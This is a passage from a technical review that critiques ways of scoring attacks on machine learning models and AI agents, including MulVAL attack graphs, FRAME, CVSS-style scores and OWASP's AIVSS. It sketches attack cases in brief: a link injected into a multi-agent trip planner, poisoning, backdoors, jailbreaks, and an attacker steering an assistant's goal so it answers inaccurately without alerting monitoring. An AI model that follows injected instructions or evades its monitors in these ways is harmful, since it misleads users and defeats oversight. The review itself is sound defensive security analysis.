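Bitton and colleagues partly addressed this problem in the second half of their work by extending MulVAL, an open-source program that builds attack graphs from facts and rules. An attack graph shows the sequences of steps an attacker could take to reach a goal in a particular network. A fact might be that a web server has a certain flaw, and a rule specifies what an attacker can do once certain conditions hold. The extension adds facts such as which data a model trains on, and rules for attacks on models. One rule is that an attacker can carry out black-box evasion if the model is vulnerable to it and the attacker can query the model and knows its task.

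To estimate the risk of a path, the method multiplies the chances of its steps and then multiplies the result by the impact. In a small example network, an attacker has two ways to make a model misread an input:

| Path | Chances of the steps | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query the model and evade it | Evasion 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Break in and poison the training data | Take over the web server 0.71; break into the data store 0.61; poison the model 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.10 |

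Poisoning does twice as much harm as evasion here but carries half the risk, because it works only if three things go right for the attacker. The graph also shows that fixing the flaw in the web server would close the poisoning path completely but would not reduce the risk of evasion. A list of severity scores could not show this.

The numbers are much less reliable than the structure. The chances 0.35, 0.61 and 0.71 come from the complexity ratings in version 2 of CVSS, not from counts of successful attacks. The published formula for attacks on models also assigns them backwards, giving the lowest chance to the best-performing attacks. This is presumably a misprint, since the worked example does the opposite. Anyone who followed the formula, though, would get a risk of 0.20 for both paths.

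This calculation barely uses the expert weights. It omits the weights for access, which is sensible because the graph works out what the attacker can reach. But the impact values seem to weight each kind of harm equally, at one-third, although the experts gave denial of service less than a third of the weight they gave information disclosure.

Later work has mostly kept attack graphs. Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *ATAG*, extended MulVAL to applications made of several AI agents, and took the probabilities from published attack success rates instead of CVSS ratings. In one example, an attacker slips a link into a request to a trip planner. The first agent passes it on, the second reads the malicious linked page, and the third sends the traveller to a dangerous place. The attack exploits a different weakness in each agent, so scoring the agents separately would not show how the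 weaknesses combine. Their database had only 44 records, from three papers and their own tests, and a success rate for one model may not hold for another. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) also used MulVAL, with AI drafting the rules, but left measuring their accuracy to future work.

Later work moved away from the fixed expert weights. *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (Habler, Bitton and colleagues, 2022) instead assesses one use of machine learning at a time in mobile networks. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) drops the panel's weights and multiplies feasibility factors for the system being assessed, so high scores on other factors can no longer make up for an attack failing a necessary condition.

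## Scoring attacks against one deployed system: FRAME

FRAME ranks attacks on machine learning for one system and one attacker at a time. Shapira and colleagues released it in August 2025 for people who know their own system well but are not experts in adversarial machine learning. They call it the first comprehensive and automated framework for assessing the risk from these attacks across different kinds of system. The general severity score that Bitton and colleagues published four years earlier gives a technique the same value regardless of the system it targets.

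### One system and one attacker

The system's owner answers 33 questions. Eleven are about impact, such as how bad it would be if the model gave wrong outputs for inputs the attacker picked, or if its training data leaked. Eighteen are about feasibility, such as how easily the attacker could alter the training data and how much the model's responses reveal. FRAME turns these 29 answers into ratings from 0 to 1. The last four answers only describe the system's type of model, task, data and field.

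All the answers assume a particular attacker. In one test case, a model ranks product reviews for an online shop, and the attacker poses as a buyer and posts reviews. An attack by an employee with access to the training data would need a separate assessment, because many of the feasibility answers would change. ChatGPT rewrites the questions to suit each system, so a general question about manipulating the model's inputs becomes one about how easy it is to submit a review.

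A fixed map then links the answers to 78 attacks by listing the feasibility factors each attack depends on and the harms it causes. For example, evasion by trial and error depends mainly on how easily the attacker can submit inputs, how well the system checks them, whether its developers design the model's input features by hand, and what feedback the attacker gets. This attack causes one harm, a wrong output for the attacker's chosen input.

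The map covers some attacks in far more detail than others. Of its 78 entries, 56 are versions of poisoning, which differ, for example, in whether the attacker has the real training data or only similar data. Five are versions of evasion, and none cover prompt injection or jailbreaks, although the questionnaire accepts "LLM" as a model's task. The owner of a chatbot could complete the assessment and get a ranking that omits the attacks that matter most.

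FRAME also has gates that give impossible attacks a score of zero. If the model never reveals confidence scores, every attack that needs them scores zero. White-box attacks score zero unless the attacker knows the model completely or can see all its internal workings.

FRAME takes impact and feasibility as explicit inputs but has no separate rating for relevance. Relevance affects the ranking indirectly, through the owner's choice of attacker and FRAME's selection of published results from similar systems. In the evaluation, experts rated the relevance of the top attacks only after FRAME had ranked them. FRAME's questions don't cover how much the attacker would want to carry out a given attack, so its "likelihood" doesn't include the chance that anyone will attempt it.

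### From answers to a score

FRAME calculates each attack's score in six steps:

1. Multiply the ratings of the factors that the attack needs: F = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ. FRAME does this once for digital attacks and once for physical ones, with a different rating for how easily the attacker can reach the model.
2. Put feasibility on a scale from 0 to 1: N = [log(F + ε) − min] / (max − min). Here min and max are the lowest and highest values of log(F + ε) among all the attacks, and ε is a small constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero.
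3. Estimate the success rate R from published results. If exact matches for the attack and system exist, FRAME uses only those. Otherwise it loosens the criteria in stages and takes a weighted average, R = Σ wᵢBᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where Bᵢ is the average success rate at stage i and closer matches have larger weights wᵢ.
4. Multiply N by R to get a likelihood for each mode, then combine the two: L = 1 − (1 − L_digital)(1 − L_physical).
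5. Combine the ratings of the harms that the attack causes: I = (1 − i₁)(1 − i₂)…(1 − iₖ).
6. Calculate the final score, 10 × L × I, with a maximum of 10.

In step 3, if close matches average 90% with a weight of 3 and looser ones average 50% with a weight of 1, the estimate is 80%. In step 4, a digital likelihood of 0.5 and a physical one of 0.2 combine to 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6.

Step 5 gives the impact formula as printed in the paper, but it cannot be right. According to the paper, impact rises with the number of harms and their severity, yet under this formula a harm rated 0.9 gives an impact of 0.1 and a harm rated 0.2 gives 0.8. Subtracting the printed product from 1 would fix this. For example, harms of 0.5 and 0.8 would give 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. A plain sum would also fix it, and would explain why the score needs a maximum. With either product formula, L and I never exceed 1, so the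 score can't exceed 10 even without a maximum.

The published scores suggest that the mistake is in the paper, not the software. Trial-and-error evasion scores 7.48 against an email filter. The printed formula could produce that score only if the impact were at least 0.748, which would require a harm rating of about 0.25 or less. But the filter's owners called this attack one of the two most serious. Anyone rebuilding FRAME from the paper would need to correct the formula first, or the most harmful attacks would tend to rank last.

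### The product-review case

These are the five highest scores for the review-ranking model. The last column shows the scores after adversarial retraining, in which developers train the model on examples of the attack so it learns to resist them.

| Attack | What the fake buyer does | Score | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion by trial and error | Posts variations of a review and sees which rank highest | 5.984 | 1.795 |
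| Evasion through a substitute model | Trains a copy on public reviews, then writes reviews that fool it | 5.593 | 1.678 |
| Slowdown by trial and error | Times how long reviews take to appear, then writes slow ones | 2.849 | 2.849 |
| Slowdown through a substitute model | Uses a copy to write reviews that take long to process | 2.737 | 2.737 |
| Model extraction | Works out the ranking model from where reviews appear | 2.682 | 2.682 |

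One figure in the paper pairs the attacks' names with the wrong scores and shows a slowdown attack in first place with 5.984. This section follows the order in the paper's text, which also agrees with the scores after retraining.

Shapira and colleagues keep the owners' answers confidential, so nobody else can recompute these scores. But a score of exactly 5.984 could come from, for example, a normalised feasibility of 1, a success rate of 0.748 and an impact of 0.8. The physical likelihood would be zero, because a review exists only online.

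The owners agreed with the order. A manipulated ranking could mislead buyers and damage the shop's reputation without anyone noticing, whereas users or administrators would probably notice slow reviews quickly.

The retraining column contains another error. FRAME multiplies the old score by the success rate after retraining, which is 30% here, but the old score already includes the success rate before retraining. It should multiply by the ratio of the two. If the earlier rate was 0.748, the new score for trial-and-error evasion should be 5.984 × 0.3 / 0.748 = 2.4, not 1.795. (The printed rule would be correct if 30% meant the share of earlier successes that remained, but the paper defines it as a success rate.)

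In this case the attack ranks fourth either way. But if the owners had rated the harm 1 instead of 0.8, the original score would have been 7.48 and the correct new score 3.0, still the highest of the five. The printed rule would give 2.24, which is below the scores of the three slowdown and extraction attacks, so the owners could wrongly conclude that retraining had dealt with the main threat. The web and PDF versions of the paper print the same two faulty formulas.

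### How a small constant can decide the ranking

Even with those corrections, the ranking can depend on ε, the constant in step 2. The paper calls it small but gives no value. If any attack has a feasibility of zero, the lowest value on the scale is log ε, so the choice of ε determines how far apart the other attacks are.

Suppose the most feasible attack has a feasibility of 1 and some other attack has zero. Here are two attacks in between:

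| Attack | Feasibility | Success rate × impact | Score if ε = 0.001 | Score if ε = 0.000001 | Score without step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.67 | 3.33 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.7 | 2.43 | 4.67 | 0.07 |

With the larger ε, the scale runs from −3 to about 0 in base-10 logarithms. A's feasibility is then about two-thirds of the way up and B's about one-third, so A leads. With the smaller ε, the scale starts at −6, and A and B are at about five-sixths and two-thirds. The gap in feasibility is now small enough that B's higher success rate and impact outweigh it, so B leads. The lead changes when ε, which is unrelated to the system or the attacker, is about 0.0005.

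As ε approaches zero, every attack with nonzero feasibility moves towards 1 on the scale. In the limit, feasibility only separates possible attacks from impossible ones, and success rate and impact determine the rest of the ranking.

The logarithm reduces the effect of multiplying many rough ratings. Some poisoning attacks need about ten factors, and rating each at 0.5 gives a product of about 0.001. Ten rough answers don't justify such a precise conclusion, especially when some of the factors overlap. But the logarithm also means that L is no longer a probability. In the example with the smaller constant, reducing feasibility from 1 to 0.01 lowers the score by only a third. A simpler fix would be to set and publish a minimum feasibility with a clear meaning, such as one chance in a thousand.

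Normalisation also makes scores hard to compare between systems. Suppose the most feasible attack on a public chatbot has a feasibility of 0.5, and the most feasible attack on a locked-down internal model has 0.01. Both become 1 after step 2, so if success rate and impact are the same, the two attacks get the same score. For a product with several models, Shapira and colleagues suggest ranking the attacks on each model and merging the lists by score. A team using the merged list could spend half its security budget on the model that hardly anyone can reach.

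Adding or removing an attack can also change the scale, so rank reversal is possible, as in other methods that normalise. If no attack has zero feasibility, the least feasible one still gets a score of zero, even when it is quite practical. For example, if the feasibilities are 1, 0.6 and 0.5, the third attack drops out of the ranking.

### What published success rates say about real attacks

The success rates come from research papers published since 2010 in selected journals and conferences. ChatGPT-4o reads each paper and records the attack, the target and the success rate. Shapira and colleagues checked 50 random records by hand and found an average accuracy of 0.8. They do not report accuracy by field, so it is unclear how many errors are in the success rates, which affect the risk scores, rather than in details such as authors' names.

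The records reflect what researchers study. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the papers and cybersecurity for 21%. Over 80% of the records are attacks on integrity, which make a model give wrong outputs, and only 4% are attacks on availability, such as slowing a model down. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) notes a similar mismatch between research on attacks, which is mostly about evasion, and the concerns of practitioners, who worry most about poisoning and model theft. A shortage of records makes the estimate of an attack's score less reliable, though it does not in itself lower the score. The two slowdown scores in the review case are probably based on results from rather different systems.

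The matching appears coarse even for evasion. Trial-and-error evasion scores 7.48 for both the email filter and a model that ranks product images, and 5.984, exactly 0.8 times as much, for both the review ranker and a model that scores product descriptions. The simplest explanation is that the owners rated the harm 1 in the first two cases and 0.8 in the other two, and that the likelihood was 0.748 in all four. If so, FRAME estimated the same likelihood for fooling an image model as for fooling an email filter. Since the attack causes only one harm, the dataset would have added nothing to the differences between these four scores.

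Success rates from different papers also often measure different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a comparison of two jailbreaks with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first rate is for the best of 392 responses to each prompt, and the second is for a single response. Evasion rates also depend on how many queries the researchers allow and how much they let the attacker change the input. FRAME's records, as described, have no field for the number of attempts, so FRAME can average such figures as if they were comparable.

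How researchers judge whether an attack succeeded can also distort the measured success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, with an automated judge that is right 80% of the time on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the measured rates average 60% and 46%. This is a smaller problem for image classifiers, where the label is usually clearly right or wrong, but it would matter if FRAME's dataset grew to include more attacks on language models.

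A well-measured rate may still not carry over to a commercial product. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried three published sticker attacks on four recent car models. The stickers are supposed to hide a stop sign or speed limit sign from the car's camera. The researchers designed them on public models, as a real attacker would have to, and drove past each sign three times:

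| Attack | Success on other models in the original paper | Success on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 10% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 10% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0% |
| Average | 51.6% | 6.7% |

Of the 30 combinations of attack, public model, car and sign, 28 failed every time and two worked every time. The order of the attacks is a bigger problem for FRAME than the low average success rate. If every published rate were too high by the same factor, the ranking would stay the same, but in this test the attack with the best published rate never worked. The test was small, with four cars at five miles an hour in good light, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

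One likely reason for the failures is that three of the four cars keep a detected sign in memory until they drive past it. To hide the sign, an attack must therefore work at every moment when the car might detect it. If there are ten such moments and the sticker has an independent 90% chance of working at each, it hides the sign only 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of the time. Memory helps attacks that make a car detect a sign that is not there, because one success is enough. With a 10% chance at each of the ten moments, such an attack succeeds 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% of the time. So a hiding attack that works 90% of the time on the model can succeed less often against the whole car than a false-sign attack that works 10% of the time on the model.

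None of these figures measures whether anyone would attempt the attack. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) points to a "striking absence" of documented cases in which criminals caused harm with adversarial examples computed from a model's gradients, the method behind much of this research. People who try to fool vision systems typically use simple tricks, such as wearing a mask. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion detection systems, where the most practical attacks are small changes made without any knowledge of the model. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases and found that academics had carried out some of them, and that it was unclear who would carry out such attacks in earnest.

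Without documented cases, a high success rate in the literature is weak evidence of high risk. Attacks may still be common, since a company may never notice that someone fooled its model. If two attacks had the same ratings and published success rates, FRAME would give them the same score, even if only researchers had ever tried one and fraudsters used the other daily.

In the review case, someone who wants to promote a product has a clear motive to post variations of a review until one ranks highly, and needs no mathematics to do it. That is a better reason to rank this attack first than its score, which is an average from research papers that probably used more elaborate methods.

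Evidence from outside the research literature could help. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (2025) combines incidents and code repositories with published work, and finds clusters of vulnerabilities in some machine-learning libraries and model hubs that have no effective way to track and fix them. FRAME's list has no entry for such flaws, so an attack through an old software library would not appear in its ranking.

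### What the evaluation tested

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six real systems. Three experts in adversarial machine learning then rated the overall accuracy of each ranking out of 10:

| System | Attacker | Top attack | Score | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review ranking | Fake buyer | Trial-and-error evasion | 5.984 | 9 |
| Email filter | Outsider who sends emails | Trial-and-error evasion | 7.48 | 9 |
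| Mobile-network traffic control | Infected devices | Poisoning with a backdoor | 7.0 | 10 |
| Product-image ranking | Seller | Trial-and-error evasion | 7.48 | 8 |
| Satellite beam control | Infected devices | Trial-and-error evasion | 7.389 | 10 |
| Product search | Seller | Trial-and-error evasion | 5.984 | 8 |

The experts also rated each of the top five attacks, on average giving the scores 9.2 out of 10 for accuracy and the attacks 8.9 for relevance. The developers and researchers who worked on each system answered a yes-or-no question about whether the top attacks were the most serious. They agreed in all six cases, though for the image ranker they agreed only about the top three.

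These are good results, but the test was easy to pass. The experts saw the ranking before they judged it, and people tend to find reasons for a plausible answer they have already seen. They also discussed each case and filled in one questionnaire together, so the results don't show whether they would have agreed independently. The developers had supplied the impact ratings. If they had rated wrong outputs as very harmful, a ranking with evasion at the top would partly reflect the opinion they had already given.

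Shapira and colleagues did not compare FRAME with any other method. FRAME ranked trial-and-error evasion first for five of the six systems, and evasion through a substitute model second for four. Giving every owner the same list, starting with these two attacks, would have matched FRAME's top two in four of the six cases without a questionnaire, and the experts might have rated that list highly too.

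The traffic-control case is the best evidence that the questionnaire adds useful information. The system retrains on data from users' devices, so an attacker who controls some of those devices can poison it by sending ordinary-looking traffic. FRAME ranked two poisoning attacks above evasion, and the experts gave that ranking the maximum score. But this is only one case, and a specialist might have spotted the poisoning risk from a short description of the system.

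In these ratings, high accuracy does not imply high relevance. FRAME ranked an attack that reconstructs training data fifth for the product-search model, with a score of 1.468. The experts rated the attack's relevance at about 2 out of 10 but considered the low score appropriate. A top-five list has five entries even when only two or three deserve attention, so owners should look at the scores as well as the order.

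The experts suggested adding a question about how many queries an attack needs. At present, an attack that takes ten queries can be rated as feasible as one that takes 10,000. In the review case, each query is a published review. If trial and error took 1,000 reviews and the shop let each account post ten a day, one fake buyer would need over three months, which would give the shop plenty of time to notice.

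In a stronger test, experts would rank the attacks before seeing FRAME's output. The test would also include some deliberately wrong rankings to check whether they get lower ratings. Better still, a team could try a sample of high-ranked and low-ranked attacks on the same system and record which work. There seems to be no independent test of either kind yet.

*Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attacks* (Malik, Muthalagu and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates losses in money. The method gives each attack a likelihood and a range of possible losses, then simulates many outcomes. For a ransomware attack on a machine-learning system, the expected loss is about $1.6 million a year, with some chance of a far larger one. An owner can compare such figures across models or with the price of a defence, which a FRAME score does not allow. But the simulation needs an estimate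 of how often attacks happen, which the success rates reported in papers do not provide.

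## Scores for attacks on language models and agents

FRAME has no entries for prompt injection or jailbreaks, so teams that run chatbots or agents need another way to score these attacks. The easiest option is a general scoring system they already use, such as CVSS. This works only if attacks that need different responses get different scores.

### Fifty-six attacks under four older systems

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, scored 56 published attacks on language models. They took eight from each of seven groups: white-box jailbreaks, black-box jailbreaks, prompt injection, evasion, model extraction, membership inference, and poisoning or backdoors. They used CVSS version 3, the SSVC decision tree and two systems with ratings out of 10:

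- DREAD averages ratings for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability.
- The OWASP Risk Rating, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), multiplies likelihood by impact. Likelihood is the average of eight factors, such as the attackers' skill and motivation, and impact covers both technical and business harm.

Three AI systems, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI, rated every attack. The researchers averaged the three ratings and measured how much the attacks in each group differed. For numbers, they used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For ratings in words, they used entropy,

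H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of attacks with a given rating. If there are two possible ratings, H is 0 when all eight attacks get the same one and 1 when they split evenly.

Most ratings hardly varied. In the DREAD results, the coefficient of variation for damage was below 10% in five of the seven groups of attacks. The highest coefficient, 21% for the reproducibility of prompt injection, seems to be an error, because the eight ratings (9, 8, 9, 8, 9, 8, 6 and 6) give 15%. CVSS's attack vector was "network" for 55 of the 56 attacks, and under SSVC, 53 had a published proof of concept but no known use by attackers. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that the older systems are inadequate for these attacks and that language models need their own scores.

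They may be right, but low spread is weak evidence for it. The coefficient of variation can also mislead. Six of the black-box jailbreaks got 8 for damage and two got 9, while six of the evasion attacks got 1 for loss of availability and two got 0. The spread is identical, but the coefficient is 5% for the first set and 58% for the second, because the second mean is close to zero. (The published figure for the second is 83%, which doesn't match the ratings.) Damage ratings out of 10 aren't on a ratio scale, so dividing by their mean doesn't make sense.

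The researchers also measured spread within each group, which does not measure how well a score distinguishes one group from another. Every model-extraction attack got "high" for loss of confidentiality and "none" for integrity, while every poisoning attack got "high" for integrity. The entropy of these ratings is zero within each group, but the integrity rating alone separates the two groups perfectly.

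Some of the similarity in scores comes from how the attacks were chosen. Nearly all came from research papers that describe a working method, so nearly all had a proof of concept. Eight black-box jailbreaks of online chatbots also have a lot in common, and a good score should reflect that. Variation alone doesn't make scores useful, since random scores would vary too. A better test would compare the scores with something else known about the attacks, such as how often each one works against the same model.

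### Where the systems disagree

The final scores vary more than many of the separate ratings do. CVSS scores for the eight poisoning attacks run from 5.3 to 9.3. Here are four of them under all four systems:

| Attack | DREAD | CVSS | OWASP Risk Rating | SSVC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBreaker, a backdoor in a code-writing model | 7.6, high | 8.5, high | 4.4, critical | Immediate |
| BackdoorLLM, a collection of backdoor attacks | 7.8, high | 9.3, critical | 4.0, critical | Immediate |
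| Poisoning of a clinical model | 7.2, high | 5.9, medium | 4.2, critical | Immediate |
| Poisoning of retrieved documents | 5.8, medium | 5.9, medium | 4.0, critical | Scheduled |

All four systems treat CodeBreaker as urgent. Poisoning the documents that an application looks up is critical under the OWASP Risk Rating, but under SSVC it can wait for a scheduled fix. The OWASP Risk Rating also gives this attack the same score as BackdoorLLM, although their CVSS scores differ by 3.4 points. This is partly because the OWASP system counts damage to finances and reputation, which CVSS leaves out.

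In *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 198 papers on attacks and defences, and rated the severity of each threat with CVSS and the OWASP Risk Rating under stated assumptions. They also examined how threats apply to different uses, such as chatbots, agents and applications that retrieve documents, and to different design choices, such as where prompts come from and which resources the model can reach.

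It matters that raters state their assumptions about the target system, because these can affect the score more than the type of attack does. For example, a malicious prompt that anyone can send to a company's assistant over the internet scores 5.3 under CVSS version 3.1 if it reveals a little private text, and 9.1 if the assistant can read and change all the company's records. Readers can correct the score for another system only if they know which case the rater had in mind.

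### Language models as raters

Averaging could be another reason for the low spread that Mansour Bahar and Wazan found, because it tends to cancel out differences. The ratings they published for the eight white-box jailbreaks make it possible to check. These are the coefficients of variation under DREAD for each rater alone and for the averaged ratings:

| Rater | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Mean |
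|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11% | 23% | 8% | 6% | 9% | 12% |
| Llama 3.2 | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 18% | 19% |
| Perplexity AI | 10% | 13% | 9% | 11% | 9% | 10% |
| Averaged ratings | 9% | 18% | 14% | 11% | 9% | 12% |

The mean of the three raters' coefficients is about 14%, compared with 12% for the averaged ratings, so averaging explains little of the low spread, at least in this group. The choice of rater affects the spread more, because Llama's ratings vary much more than the others'.

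Averaging causes a different problem in CVSS, whose ratings are words. GPT-4o rated the loss of confidentiality "high" for all eight white-box jailbreaks, and the other two raters chose "none". The average became "low", which no rater had chosen. The researchers then calculated the score from the averaged ratings, and the result can lie outside the range of the raters' own scores. For one jailbreak, the three raters' scores were 7.9, 7.4 and 7.5, but the combined score was 8.5. For one poisoning attack, the raters' scores were 7.4, 5.7 and 5.9, but the combined score was 5.3. Using the median of the three scores would have kept the result within their range.

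The raters were not fully independent either, because a person checked their reasoning and questioned answers that looked wrong. This corrected some misunderstandings, as when GPT-4o took "discoverability" to mean how well researchers knew about an attack. But when GPT-4o gave two jailbreaks identical ratings under the OWASP system, the researchers asked for distinct evaluations. GPT-4o then changed some of the numbers, which increased the spread the researchers were measuring.

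Other answers were inconsistent. Perplexity AI rated the loss of confidentiality from the first white-box jailbreak "none" under CVSS and 8 out of 10 under the OWASP Risk Rating. Llama gave three membership-inference attacks the same 15 OWASP ratings, but their published scores are 4.6, 3.4 and 3.4. The formula gives 4.5 for all three if the product is divided by 10, as in the other published scores.

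Mansour Bahar and Wazan validated the method on nine older software flaws that people had already scored. The combined CVSS ratings matched the human ratings completely for seven of the nine flaws, but the SSVC answers matched completely for only one. The CVSS ratings had been public for years, so the models may have reproduced them from their training data. The researchers attribute the differences between the models' and people's scores mainly to changes since people scored the flaws. Such changes could explain why two flaws no longer counted as under attack, but they hardly explain why the models gave three flaws a lower technical impact than people had.

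These raters date from 2024, and current models probably make fewer such mistakes. A fair test of a newer model would use flaws that people scored after its training ended and have the model rate each one several times in separate conversations.

### The OWASP score for agents

The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) keeps CVSS and adds points for what an agent can do. OWASP published version 0.5 in 2025 and version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). According to OWASP, the new version updates the quantitative model, revises the descriptions of ten core risks, and takes account of over 1,000 public comments. Because of these changes, scores from the two versions shouldn't be ranked together.

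*OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) reported that version 1.0 of the scoring system was due in 2026. The security vendor Spektion still listed version 0.8 as current in mid-2026.

The assessor starts with the flaw's CVSS 4.0 base score, then rates ten factors as 0, 0.5 or 1:

| Factor | When it scores 1 |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent acts on live or critical systems without human approval |
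| Tools | It has broad, powerful tools |
| Language | Prompts in ordinary language directly drive its plans and tool use |
| Context | It acts on a broad range of signals from its surroundings |
| Non-determinism | Its behaviour varies widely and the guardrails are weak |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | It keeps memories across sessions |
| Identity | It can take on other roles or permissions |
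| Multi-agent | It works in complex arrangements with other agents |
| Self-modification | It can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

If B is the base score and F is the sum of the ten factors, then

uplift = (10 − B) × F/10 × T

AIVSS = (B + uplift) × M,

rounded to one decimal place. T is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a proof of concept exists and 0.5 if no exploit is known. M is 1 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial and 0.67 for strong. Unless the assessor has evidence for other values, T is 0.97 and M is 1.

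In one of OWASP's worked cases, an attacker gradually changes the goal of a long-running assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers without alerting the monitoring system. The base score is 2.1. The assistant scores 1 on six factors (language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification), 0.5 on autonomy and 0 on the rest, so F is 6.5. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, and the final score is 7.1, which is high.

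When the uplift is this large, OWASP advises restricting the agent before trying to fix the technical flaw. If the team clears the assistant's memory after each session, persistence falls to 0.5. If the team also stops the assistant from changing its own goals, self-modification falls to 0. Together, these changes lower F to 5 and the score to 5.9, which is medium. This is more useful than a severity score alone because the team can see which permissions raised the number.

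### What the uplift does to a ranking

OWASP works through one case for each of its ten core risks:

| Core risk | CVSS base score | Sum of factors | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and multi-agent exploitation | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
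| Interaction with critical systems | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| Memory and context manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Goal and instruction manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

OWASP warns that the AIVSS uplift can significantly change the order of the CVSS scores. In OWASP's own ten cases, the uplift breaks one tie and swaps the order of cascading failures and identity impersonation. CVSS rates three of the cases critical, three high, three medium and one low, while AIVSS rates seven critical and three high. OWASP tells users to treat scores in the same band as equivalent, so the seven critical cases count as equal. By the standard that Mansour Bahar and Wazan applied to older scores, AIVSS distinguishes these cases less well than CVSS does.

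The algebra explains why. If k = T × F/10, the score before mitigation is

(1 − k) × B + k × 10.

This is a weighted average of the CVSS score and 10. The weight on 10, k, increases with the agent's capability. In the goal manipulation case, k is 0.63, so each CVSS point adds 0.37 to the result. The flaws in a company's agents will therefore have closer scores the more capable those agents are.

The formula can also give a high score to a flaw with no impact. CVSS scores such a flaw zero, but with k at 0.63, AIVSS would raise that to 6.3. OWASP says that patching a flaw without restricting the agent won't materially reduce the score. The formula behaves that way, since cutting the base score from 2.1 to zero lowers the result only from 7.1 to 6.3. But if a patch removes the flaw completely, the attack no longer works, however capable the agent is.

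Mitigation, by contrast, can affect the score too much. Strong mitigation multiplies the whole score by 0.67, so no flaw with strong mitigation can score above 6.7, which is medium. The tool misuse case would fall from 9.9 to 6.6, well below the base score that OWASP describes as a floor. In that case, the choice between three levels of mitigation can change the score more than all ten factors combined, which add only half a point. OWASP calls the 0.67 multiplier provisional and plans to calibrate it with data from organisations that use the system.

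AIVSS also treats ranks as quantities. OWASP cautions that AIVSS scores are ordinal and that users should not average them, but the formula adds to and multiplies a CVSS 4.0 score, which is also ordinal.

A decision tree would avoid that arithmetic. AIVSS doesn't contain one, but the project is drafting an SSVC-based companion to the score. It could help most when attacks all score as critical, by assigning them different actions.

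### Overlapping factors and unproven weights

The ten factors are not independent. An agent that writes and runs its own code will usually score on all three of tools, autonomy and self-modification. Most agents built on language models will get at least 0.5 for language and non-determinism. Opacity gets 1 in all ten of OWASP's cases, so it raises every score but doesn't help rank the cases. OWASP chose those cases to illustrate serious risks, so a sample of ordinary agents might vary more.

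All the factors have equal weight. OWASP's guidance doesn't derive the weights from data or from a survey of trade-offs. Equal weights are a reasonable default when nobody has good evidence for different ones, but OWASP also publishes a table of the factors that matter most for each core risk, and the formula doesn't use it. For untraceability, the table lists opacity, identity and non-determinism. If only those three counted, the score for that case would rise from 8.3 to 9.1 and become critical.

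Raters could also reasonably disagree about the factors. The rubric gives 1 for self-modification only if an agent can alter its tools or control flow, or generate or run code. The assistant in the goal manipulation case gets 1 because it "updates its own goal state", but this seems closer to the description of 0.5, which is for an agent that can change only its own prompts or settings. With 0.5, F is 6 and the score is 6.7, so the case drops from high to medium.

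In the impersonation case, an attacker uses a deepfake to extort a chief executive. Several of the ratings describe the attacker's agent, but another assessor might rate the company's system instead and get a very different total.

The score depends at least as much on the scenario as on the category. The tool misuse case is also a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker's instructions make an agent infect internal systems. It scores 9.9, while the goal manipulation case scores 7.1. A team that ranked the categories by their published scores would treat goal manipulation as the least urgent, although the gap exists mostly because OWASP chose a mild example.

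OWASP's scoring guidance reports no test of whether different assessors reach the same result. A fairly easy test would be to give several teams the same description of an agent and compare their factor ratings before the teams discuss them. The test should compare the ratings as well as the final scores, because the formula shrinks disagreements about CVSS. If two assessors' base scores differ by two points and k is 0.8, their AIVSS scores differ by only 0.4. The final scores could therefore look consistent simply because nearly everything scores above 9.

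### Adjusted risks and averaged success rates

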